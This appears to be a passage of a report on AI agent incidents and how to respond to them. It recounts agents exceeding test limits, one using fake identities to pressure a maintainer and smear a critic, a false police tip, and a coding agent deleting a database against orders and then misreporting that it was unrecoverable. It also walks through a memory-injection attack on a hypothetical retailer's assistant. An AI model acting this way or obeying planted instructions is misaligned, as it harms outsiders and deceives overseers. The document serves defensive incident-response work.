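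Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of the changes that followed, a program that now monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not need to escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

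In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent then used another fake account to try to discredit the person who had warned the maintainer, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir. To Demir and the maintainer, this looked like a dispute with human strangers, and AISI didn't yet know its own agent was behind it.

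The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI published its first account on 4 August and found no evidence of resulting harm.

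AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A configuration error had made some tasks look impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed.

It was unclear in August whether the agent had thought the people were real. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

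### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and comparatively old model, was working on an assignment from Anthropic to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one of these pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

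The tip was marked as spam, so it probably caused the police little trouble, but this also meant nobody had a reason to ask where it came from. It contained no malware and involved no break-in, and a false message from an AI agent looks much like one from a prankster. Only Anthropic had the records that could explain the tip.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

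Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use. In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Most of the cases involved working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

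Readers could reasonably disagree about whether the tip was a control incident. Nobody told Claude to mislead the police, but Anthropic had told it to carry out tasks on web pages that nobody had checked first. Claude breached an implicit limit that most employees would understand without being told.

### How long the affected parties waited

| Incident | When the agent acted | How the operator found out | When it told those affected |
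|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Gathering records for METR in August | After the August discovery |
| Anthropic's three other test incidents | From April 2026 | Review of old records, from 23 July | From 27 July |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Security alert on 19 July | 20 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's police tip | 18 July | Internal investigation | 7 October |
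| AISI's test | 25–28 July | Security alert on 28 July | GitHub before AISI's first report on 4 August |

Security alerts exposed the OpenAI and AISI cases within days or weeks, because the agents had produced unusual traffic or misused accounts. Anthropic's other cases stayed hidden for up to seven months, until somebody reviewed the records. That review was possible only because Anthropic had kept them. If an operator deletes its agents' records after a month, it might never learn of such an incident, and the victim might not either.

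The count of known cases is therefore incomplete. Google and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think there could have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. That is a guess, and Anthropic's wider search is evidence against it for serious cases. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as bad as the four known incidents. But Claude is an imperfect judge of these records, given how easily another Claude model's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors.

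### Agents in ordinary use

The break-ins are weak evidence of how often a company's everyday agent will do something similar, because the testers had asked for hacking and removed protections that customers normally have. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both companies were assessing their own products, but it's plausible that filters designed to stop hacking would stop most of it.

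Those filters are less relevant when an agent causes damage with access it already has. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to make any more changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' live databases from their development databases.

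This was a commercial product doing the kind of work it was sold for, and the agent didn't have to break into anything. Lemkin noticed quickly because the missing data was Lemkin's own. Agents can also affect outsiders. Pogorelec describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicines in June 2026 and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, including files that were not public. It apparently did not reach any personal medical information.

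Nobody has a good measure of how common these incidents are. In the Trellix survey, companies that had experienced insider incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems. That figure mixes trivial incidents with serious ones, and Trellix sells products for dealing with such incidents.

Many companies would probably record a case like Lemkin's as an outage. The IT team would restore the backup, confirm that the application worked and close the ticket, but the agent would still have the access that let it delete the data.

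## Where does a standard playbook fail, and what has to replace the failing step?

Suppose the furniture retailer also runs a customer-service assistant that answers customers by chat and email. It can look up orders in the customer database and send emails. It also keeps notes in a memory shared across all customers and consults them when a similar question comes up.

On Monday 2 March, an attacker claiming to have a broken sofa messages the assistant. The attacker mentions in passing that the retailer's repair partner now charges a £45 inspection fee, payable by bank transfer, and needs each claimant's order details sent to a certain email address. The assistant adds this false procedure to an existing staff note, which says that sofa frames carry a five-year warranty. From then on, it mentions the fee to customers who ask about the warranty and emails their names, addresses and order details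 to the attacker. On Monday 23 March, a customer phones to complain about the fee, and an employee realises that it doesn't exist.

This incident is invented, but researchers have demonstrated its central step. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no direct access to an agent's memory uses ordinary-looking queries to make the agent write malicious records there. In one test, other people later asked a medical agent about a patient, and it used the planted records to give them a wrong rationale for treatment.

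CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS. Three other organisations have published guidance that bears on the retailer's problem. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025). Microsoft sets out general principles in *Incident response for AI*, and in June it added a playbook for investigating its own AI products (Microsoft, 2026). The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, is more conceptual and leaves detailed procedures for later documents. All of them extend ordinary incident response rather than replace it. They are mostly expert advice. Microsoft describes steps it uses in its own operations but doesn't publish results.

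### Detecting an attack that has no signature

A SOC usually detects an intrusion by matching files and traffic against known signs of attack, or by noticing that an account is behaving oddly. The retailer's email scanner had nothing to match, because the hostile message contained no malware. The assistant then used its own account to read orders and send emails, which looked normal because it does both all day.

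*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), by consultants at Deloitte Italy, discusses almost the same situation, in which a company discovers that someone has been successfully injecting prompts into its assistant for three weeks. It says that very few organisations have a documented response for this. OWASP puts companies that learn of AI incidents from user complaints at the lowest of its four detection levels, and the retailer is at that level.

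The replacement step begins with better logs. Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches the assistant made, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. CoSAI adds the model version and an identifier that links the steps of one session. With these records, an analyst could trace the £45 fee from a customer's chat back to the note, and from the note to the message of 2 March.

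Microsoft's investigation playbook relies more on metadata (who used the assistant, when, and which files or services it touched). For the retailer, metadata would show that the assistant read an order and sent an email, which is normal. The text would show that the email went to a "repair partner" nobody had heard of. But the text also contains customers' personal information, and Microsoft's general guidance warns that strong privacy settings can leave investigators with too little evidence. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls and a time limit on storage. If the retailer set that limit at 14 days, it lost the original message a week before anyone looked for it.

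Logs are useful only if something in them triggers an alert, and many of the suggested alerts depend on a high volume of activity. One of OWASP's example rules triggers when a single IP address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, Microsoft treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as unusual enough to check, and warns that a jailbreak flag is a possible signal, not a confirmed attack. These rules might have caught the retailer's attacker testing different wordings, but not the final attempt, which was a single message.

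CoSAI's playbook for memory injection has a more promising step, in which software checks each new memory entry for unexpected changes in meaning, duplicates and suspicious chains of reasoning. The timing matters because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains, writing to memory turns an attack on a single run into a long-lasting problem. Still, a note about an inspection fee looks much like a real business rule, so a check on wording could easily pass it.

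Checking what the assistant does would probably work better here. It normally sends a customer's details only to that customer, so the retailer could hold any email that would send them to anyone else. This rule would have stopped the leak at the first warranty question, however the attacker worded it. It would also hold legitimate emails to couriers until someone listed the exceptions, and it would not catch the false fee.

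### Triage when the first symptom is a wrong answer

The retailer first hears of the attack as a complaint about bad customer service. A fee that the model invented looks identical in a transcript to one that a criminal planted, so an employee could reasonably conclude that the assistant made the fee up, as language models sometimes do. OWASP describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot, which nobody had attacked, gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation.

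The analyst can tell them apart by checking what the assistant read before it answered. This takes minutes if the log lists the notes it retrieved. Without that list, the retailer may apologise, refund one customer and close the case while the leak continues.

Triage normally next sorts the incident by type. The leaked order details fit "data breach", but the false fee doesn't fit ransomware, account takeover, denial of service or any other usual type. Microsoft warns that without categories for such harms, a triage process "will default to 'other'" and lose information. CoSAI's lists include poisoned training data and hostile instructions in outside documents, but they also need an entry for poisoned memory, which already has two playbooks in the same framework.

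The guides also differ on how to judge severity. OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on five dimensions and uses the highest score for the whole incident. The retailer might assign these scores:

- 1 for availability, because the assistant never stopped working
- 2 for functioning, because most answers were correct
- 3 for money and reputation
- 3 for the effort of repair
- 4 for data, because personal details went to a criminal

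The incident is therefore critical, although the average score is only 2.6. The rule prevents mild scores from hiding a serious leak, but one overcautious score can trigger a company-wide response. Microsoft relies less on numbers and says that severity frameworks should guide judgement, because who is affected and how matters more for AI than standard security metrics can express. For example, wrong medical information is worse than a wrong trivia answer. The retailer can use OWASP's score to decide whom to alert, then adjust the response as it learns more about the customers.

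The team also has to work out how far the damage extends, which means counting conversations instead of the infected machines it would count in a malware case. OWASP also includes every decision that the bad output influenced, and Meghnagi and colleagues add everything the assistant could have reached, whether or not it did. Until the team can use the logs to narrow this down, the retailer has to assume that the whole customer database is at risk.

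### What to switch off

Handlers usually contain an incident by isolating a machine or disabling an account. In this case, the attacker has no account at the retailer, and the machine that runs the assistant is healthy. The team could instead stop any of five things.

| What the team stops | What this achieves | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Nothing useful, because a replacement model reads the same note | The leak and the false fee continue |
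| The memory | The assistant no longer reads the note | It loses its good notes too, and a hasty reset destroys evidence |
| The email and database tools | No more order details leave | Customers using chat still hear about the fee |
| The assistant's credentials | The same, and anyone who copied the credentials loses access too | Customers using chat still hear about the fee |
| The whole service | Both harms stop | Every customer waits for a human |

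The guides disagree about whether containment comes first. CoSAI tells teams to make forensic copies before containment, including the model's files and the database that holds its memory. Microsoft puts containment before investigation and aims to reduce the active harm within the first hour. OWASP's example target for a critical incident is to begin containment in less than 15 minutes. A team that first spends an hour copying a large database misses OWASP's target, and more customers receive the false advice in the meantime. But CoSAI has a good reason for its order, because its containment steps for an assistant with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would both erase the evidence of how the attacker got in.

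The retailer can satisfy both concerns by starting with steps that change no evidence. It revokes the assistant's credentials, which stops the leak, and disconnects the memory without deleting it. Then it makes the copies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends a similar order for agents with a hidden trigger: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic and make shared storage read-only. These measures work even when nobody knows where the hostile content is. Read-only storage also stops a running agent from rewriting its notes while investigators read them.

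Japan's AI Safety Institute is more concerned about shutting down too much. It wants teams to contain an incident at the smallest possible unit, by separately switching off outside connections, individual modules or writes to memory. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker plants an instruction in a call centre's list of standard answers, and the AI assistant starts telling everyone that returns are free. An unprepared company is overwhelmed by returns, can't find the cause and suspends its use of AI, while a prepared one switches to a backup list without customers noticing.

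That outcome requires two abilities, which the institute calls observability and controllability. A team with only controllability can stop the assistant but can't see which part is at fault, so it tends to stop everything. The retailer is in this position on the morning of 23 March, so it should begin with the broad measures and restore functions as it learns more. The assistant could return to chat within the hour, without memory or tools but with a fixed page of warranty terms written by staff. Even this requires the team to have already built a way to cut one connection without redeploying the entire application. Meghnagi and colleagues tell organisations to test that mechanism in advance.

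Automated containment could be even faster. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's own execution loop, and Japan's institute imagines an AI "Incident Judge" that infers the cause and chooses the smallest effective response. *AIR* acknowledges that the system's protection depends on the quality of the rules and of the agent's reasoning. A memory attack may corrupt that reasoning, because an agent that has read the retailer's note has reason to believe that emailing the "repair partner" is normal. It would be safer to leave the judgment to a separate monitor that doesn't read the same memory, and the institute asks for controls that an anomaly in the AI system can't affect.

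### Removing the cause when there is no code to patch

The retailer's incident handlers have no malware to delete, and an engineer who read all of the assistant's code might find no flaw to fix. The assistant read a message and saved it as useful, as its designers intended. Microsoft warns that bad behaviour can result from a combination of training, context and retrieved text, so an investigation may never isolate one defect. Microsoft advises teams to continue without waiting for certainty.

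OWASP's guide is weakest on eradication. Its steps for attacks on AI systems are to verify model files, clean training data, retrain the model, require signed code and change keys. The retailer could complete nearly all of them and still have the note, because they suit attacks that tamper with the model, which the retailer's attacker never did.

CoSAI's memory playbook fits much better. The team suspends access to the affected part of the memory and gives its AI security specialists a copy, along with the logs and the suspected chain of hostile queries. The specialists compare the suspicious entries with earlier, harmless ones. They then delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset the agent if the attack has affected its planning. The playbook goes straight from cleanup to logging the incident, so a team should add the testing CoSAI recommends elsewhere in the framework. The playbook may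 also need rewriting before software can run it. CoSAI presents its playbooks in CACAO, a standard format for automated procedures, but this one uses a playbook type and a kind of step that are missing from CoSAI's summary of the standard.

The hard part of cleaning a poisoned memory is deciding which entries are bad. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven cleaning methods on a memory containing 30 hostile entries of five kinds. It scored each method on how much poison it removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. The best method scored 0.64. It removed everything that came from an untrusted source, regardless of content, which eliminated four of the five kinds.

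In the fifth kind, which includes the retailer's case, a hostile instruction sits inside a legitimate entry from a trusted source, and every automatic method short of wiping the memory failed to remove it. The note about the five-year warranty has a staff member's name on it, so a purge by source would leave it in place. Deleting the note would remove the true warranty terms along with the false fee. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. It also concludes that provenance and rollback recover a memory better than a search for odd content, which is a reason to doubt the detector at the start of CoSAI's playbook. The test used *memorywire*'s own format, which records the source of every entry, so a company without such records couldn't expect the same result.

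Other researchers look for the entries that caused the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each stored memory contributed to a harmful action, searches for structural anomalies, and uses both results to rank suspect memories for removal. Removing them substantially reduced the attack's success in tests on question answering and on longer tasks. The retailer could do a simple version by hand, removing one note at a time from a copy of the assistant, asking about the warranty, and checking when the fee disappears. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories while reinforcing good ones, because the two are so entangled that removing only the suspicious ones can damage useful knowledge.

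Deleting the right note may not be enough. An assistant that summarises its notes may have copied the fee into a weekly digest, and may have planned repairs on the assumption that customers had paid. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example in which three poisoned memories held the same wrong conclusion at different levels of detail. Some of the repair methods it compared deleted the memories and still got the wrong answer, while a full reset lost information that the agent needed. The paper's own method deleted all three memories, cancelled the steps that had depended on them, and ran those steps again. This is one example, selected by the people who developed the method, but the same reasoning applies to the retailer. Its team has to search for the note and everything derived from it.

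Finally, the retailer has to close the route the attacker used. It could prevent messages from outsiders from changing notes that affect other customers, or have an employee approve such changes. Blocking the sender and the phrase "inspection fee" is worth doing in the first hour, but Microsoft calls blocklists "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt. Microsoft's team first stops the active harm, then spends about 24 hours searching for related cases, and only afterwards fixes the source.

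Investigators may want an AI model's help to read three weeks of conversations, but a commercial model may refuse because the logs contain attack text, as Hugging Face discovered in July. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise organisations to arrange access to another model in advance, such as an open-weight one in an isolated environment. CoSAI adds that hostile text in the logs can also attack the AI tool that analyses them.

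### How many replays are enough?

Engineers normally confirm a bug by repeating the input that triggered it, then repeat that input after the repair to confirm the fix. A language model's output is often partly random, so a malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next. The retailer's team can still replay the prompt in an isolated copy of the system with invented customers, but it needs to do so many more times.

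Suppose the assistant fails with probability p each time it answers a certain question. The probability that n independent runs all show no failure is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs that probability to be at most 0.05, which requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

| Failures per run | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
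| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a failure happens 2% of the time, an analyst who replays the interaction ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. So a customer's complaint could easily be correct even if the support team couldn't reproduce the problem.

The same formula helps after a fix. If the failure rate were still 1%, the team would see 300 clean runs in a row only about 5% of the time, so after 300 clean runs it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately this upper limit. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team knows that the fix is incomplete.

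A 1% limit on the failure rate may not be good enough. If the assistant answers 2,000 warranty questions a month, up to 20 customers could still hear about the fee. The team also needs to know how often the assistant failed before the fix. If it failed only 0.5% of the time, 300 runs would all come back clean 22% of the time even without a fix.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. An assistant with memory can easily break independence, because it may save something in one run and read it in the next, so the team should restore the same memory before every run. It should also turn off any cache that returns a stored answer, or it may count one answer 300 times. The team also has to keep the model version fixed.

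Running 30 different questions ten times each gives 300 runs, but some questions may fail almost always and others almost never. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information and the team has only 30 observations. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, not the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. If all 300 runs use the original customer's wording, the result applies only to that wording.

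Attackers create a bigger problem because they search for wordings that work instead of picking questions at random, and they can change their approach whenever a filter blocks them. The assistant could pass 300 replays of the old message and fail every time against a new one. Attackers can also keep trying. If the assistant fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Clean replays can show that the known failure has become rare under the tested conditions. To learn about new attacks, the retailer needs people who try to break the repaired assistant, which CoSAI and OWASP both recommend. If these testers find no way in, that is also evidence, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

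### Which version is clean?

To recover from ransomware, a company restores the latest backup from before the attack. The retailer noticed its problem on 23 March, but every backup since 2 March contains the false fee. Ordinary tampering checks may miss the change because the assistant edited the note with its own valid account. If the retailer keeps backups for only two weeks, it has no clean copy of the memory.

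Suppose the retailer does have a backup from 1 March. Restoring it removes the attack along with three weeks of useful notes. If the assistant writes 40 notes a day, that is 840 notes, which would take one employee 28 hours to review at two minutes each. OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are eradication within four hours and restored service within eight. The retailer can meet these targets only if it restores the old memory first and adds the later notes back as staff approve them. Records of each note's source would speed this up, because staff could start with the notes that outsiders had influenced.

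Whether to replace the model is a separate decision from restoring the memory. OWASP's recovery steps concentrate on the model, with checks on its behaviour, outputs and resistance to renewed attacks. These checks are reasonable, but nothing in this incident suggests that anyone altered the model. If the team replaced the model and the memory at the same time, it wouldn't know which change had helped. The team also has to check which versions of the model and memory ran together. If the vendor updated the model on 12 March, the restored memory has never been used with the current model, and the retailer should test that combination before customers use it.

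It should also test questions unrelated to warranties. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a stricter instruction or a new filter can change an AI system's behaviour in apparently unrelated areas. For example, an assistant that now flags every mention of money might refuse genuine refund requests. They recommend keeping a standard set of hostile and ordinary test cases and running it after each change.

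*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises rebuilding each data store the agent can change from a protected source known to be good, and restoring the agent's permissions gradually. The retailer might let the assistant read orders first, then draft emails for staff to approve, and only later send them. Backups should be out of the assistant's reach so that it can't delete them if it is compromised.

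After an ordinary patch, one successful test may be enough to close a case. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of an AI repair, without specifying its length, because one successful test can't show reliably how a system with variable behaviour will act. The retailer could have staff approve the assistant's emails until 300 real warranty conversations have passed without a problem, which would take four or five days at 2,000 a month. Real customers vary their questions more than a test script does. Staff would then have to continue with lighter checks for much longer, since the first attack stayed hidden for three weeks.

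Cleaning the memory doesn't reverse what the assistant has already done. The attacker still has the order details, and some customers have paid £45. Someone has to use the logs to identify them, correct the false advice and warn them about further fraud.

### Steps that need no replacement

The ordinary data-breach and payment-fraud playbooks cover this last task, and they work well here. OWASP says ordinary response steps also apply to AI incidents in general: a prompt injection may require a firewall change, investigators still have to document who handled the evidence, and organizations still have to report leaks to regulators on time.

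Incident command also works the same way. Microsoft wants one person in charge, who doesn't have to be the leading technical expert. In CoSAI's example of divided responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out. Microsoft also wants staff to raise suspicions early without fear of blame. The employee who took the phone call on 23 March needs to know whom to tell, just as they would with a suspicious email.

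Revoking credentials is the most valuable of the unchanged steps because it doesn't require understanding the model, finding the note or reproducing the failure. If the assistant has its own account, an analyst can cut it off from the database and the email system in minutes, using the same controls as for a stolen employee account. This is harder when the assistant runs with the permissions of whichever employee is using it, or has delegated part of a task to another agent. The analyst then has to find every credential in use, and disabling one account may leave the others working.

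## What should a report on an AI incident record?

Once the furniture retailer has stopped the leak and cleaned its assistant's memory, it has to write down what happened for readers who need different facts. Its engineers will read the report to prevent a repeat. The assistant's vendor may have other customers with the same weakness, and a lawyer may want to know who was responsible. An engineer needs the exact model version and the text the model received to reproduce the failure, while a court is more interested in proof that nobody has changed the evidence since.

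*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unresolved which of these purposes a report should serve, what information each purpose requires, and how the requirements should change between a first report and later ones. The September 2026 paper by Pustozerova and colleagues is a good starting point because it deals specifically with attacks on agents, though it also leaves open which items should be compulsory.

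The editors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, wrote the paper from contributions by 23 experts in universities, companies and other organisations. The experts are co-authors, but each contributed within their own speciality and didn't necessarily endorse every part, so the list of 17 elements is a collection of expert advice rather than a consensus. The editors call the list preliminary and report no trial in which incident handlers used it.

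### What the agent read, wrote and was free to do

Six of the elements describe the agent and its trajectory. Message histories contain what the user and the agent wrote to each other, so the retailer would find the attacker's message of 2 March there. Reasoning tokens are the text the model produced while working towards an action, and would include its stated reasons for emailing order details to a stranger.

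Data provenance records the source and version of outside information, while a separate element records everything the agent read and every change it wrote. The retailer needs both because the false inspection fee was in a note with a staff member's name on it, so provenance alone would point to an innocent employee. The record of writes would show that the assistant changed the note on 2 March, right after a customer's message.

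Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for data that rarely changes, but they want a full copy of any memory the agent can edit. They also want the agent's full context throughout the trajectory, although their table has no separate row for it. This matters because hostile text may exist only while the agent is running. For example, an attacker could put an instruction on a web page, wait for the agent to read it and then take it down.

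The last two elements in this group are theoretical and effective autonomy. Theoretical autonomy is what the design allows the agent to do without approval, and effective autonomy is what it did without approval during the incident. Suppose the retailer's design required staff to approve emails to unfamiliar addresses, but somebody had switched that check off during the Christmas rush. A report that recorded only the design would describe a check that wasn't running. Even a recorded approval is limited evidence, because the person who gave it may not have read what they were approving.

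### Tools, permissions and delegation

Seven elements describe what the agent could do and on whose authority. One of them, trust boundaries, shows which parts of the system were supposed to treat data from which other parts as reliable. This element comes closest to the root cause at the retailer, where the memory accepted text from strangers and the assistant later treated it as company policy.

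Under the scheme, a report should list both the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with the exact inputs and responses. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The details of each call help an investigator distinguish causes that look alike from outside. The agent may have chosen the wrong tool or given the right tool a wrong input. The tool may have been malicious, or a hijacked agent may have misused a tool that worked correctly, as the retailer's email tool did.

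Another element covers changes to the underlying operating system. These are hard to record usefully, because a raw log may show only that the agent clicked on a certain region of a web page, while the investigator needs to know that the region was the "approve" button. Security researchers call this the semantic gap, and it remains an open problem for agents.

Agent identity shows whether the agent was using its own permissions or an employee's. The delegation chain shows who started the task and which people or agents passed it on. The group also includes authentication tokens, the digital keys that opened each tool. These are useful, but a working key copied into a report would give access to everyone who read it. It would be safer to record a label that identifies the key, along with the time the retailer revoked it.

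### How several agents worked together

The remaining four elements apply when several agents or models are involved. They are the architecture as designed, the architecture as it ran, the protocols that coordinated the agents, and the messages between them.

A report should record how the agents actually communicated, as well as how the system was designed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used an improvised message board, which a description of the design would have missed because they were designed to work separately. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote their scheme for security incidents, but they suggest that its description of the agent could also be used for cases like this one, where the agents exceeded their limits without an attacker.

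An incident can also arise from a combination of agents that each work as intended. To reconstruct it, an investigator has to put the agents' actions in order, which is difficult if the machines' clocks are out of sync or messages arrive late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the records coherent. That works well within one company, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, which shared no such layer with its intruder.

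### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

The *Singapore Consensus* recommends logging an agent's reasoning too, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) disagree in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their system logs each action an agent proposes, the checks on it, any human approval and the result, but leaves out the reasoning. They object that the reasoning's form varies between models and versions, that it can expose private information and trade secrets, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to store it.

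*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) considers a model's reasoning useful for finding almost any kind of cause but warns that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Reruns of Anthropic's test incidents, for example, undermined the explanation that Claude's own reasoning had suggested. The retailer should still keep the reasoning if its contract allows, because the reasoning may lead an investigator to the right note within minutes. Tool calls are better evidence of what the assistant did, and controlled replays better show why it did it.

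### What other schemes add

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident and work out which records could confirm them, adapting methods used to investigate accidents in fields such as aviation. System factors are causes that arise in development, such as flawed training data or poorly written standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a hostile email or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are an agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

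Their list includes several items missing from the 17 elements: the exact version of the model and the system, settings such as the random seed, a log of software changes, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. The retailer would need the model version and settings to run any of the replays described in the previous section.

This earlier framework's worked example is EchoLeak, the attack that made Microsoft's Copilot leak data, so Pustozerova and colleagues are a little unfair to describe the framework as focused on non-security incidents. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed and that the hostile email was in the inbox. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's command for the user's request, or had identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway. An engineer might fix those two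 failures differently. The newer scheme's main advance is to add memory reads and writes, delegation, trust boundaries and links between agents.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes the vulnerability separately from the incident, because one flaw can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. Its form records which security measures were in place, whether the attacker got around them, what harm followed and whether other AI systems might be affected. The 17 elements describe an agent in detail but cover none of this, and without an entry for harm they can't serve as a complete report.

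This form has had more testing than the others. It began with calls to 12 experts, and two of its authors then tried it on 16 incidents. Later, three authors tagged the same five incidents. On average, two authors shared 71% of all the tags they used between them. They disagreed most about harm, and also about whether an incident could happen to other systems. Five incidents is a small sample, and the people who designed the form should find it easier to use than a tired analyst would. Some early readers found it bureaucratic. It doesn't cover agents, although Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension.

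*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) focuses on the flaw itself. Its 15 elements include the affected products, the root cause, how hard the flaw is to exploit and whether a fix exists. It also adds an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of a model's data, code and other components. This record would be the most useful one for another shop using the same assistant, because the shop could check whether its own product was affected. But the record has no place for the chat on 2 March or for what the assistant did over the next three weeks.

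Official standards focus more on harm. ETSI, a European standards body, sets out a common record for AI incidents of every kind in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026). The record has 30 fields, but only eight are compulsory, including a description, the severity and the type of harm. An optional field gives the system's maximum autonomy, which reflects what the design allowed more than what happened. A separate part of the standard covers security. NIST has presented a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, that adapts the OECD's reporting framework into a "minimally sufficient" set of data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes similarly broad components for a compulsory report, such as the type of incident, the harm, technical data and the people affected.

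| Scheme | What it mainly describes | Memory changes | Individual tool calls | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pustozerova and colleagues | An agent under attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ezell and colleagues | Possible causes of an agent incident | No separate item | Yes | Only how the agent got access to a tool |
| Bieringer and colleagues | An attack on an AI system, and the flaw behind it | No | No | No |
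| Fazelnia and colleagues | A flaw in AI software | No | No | No |
| ETSI, common record | Any AI incident and its harm | No | No | No |

A reporter could describe a memory change in the free-text fields of any of these forms, but the description would be hard to search for later. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check on the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the log and the queries, so real investigators may see a smaller difference.

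### Two reports on the retailer's incident

The table below shows two hypothetical reports on the false £45 inspection fee. The conventional report uses the email, login and database records that most companies keep. The AI-aware report also uses logs of the assistant's context, memory and tool calls.

| Question | Conventional report | AI-aware report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The assistant's account emailed order details to an outside address, and some customers paid a false fee | The same |
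| When did it start? | 3 March, when the first email left | 2 March, when the assistant changed a shared note |
| How did the attacker get in? | Unknown, with no malware and no unusual login | Through a customer chat, with the message attached |
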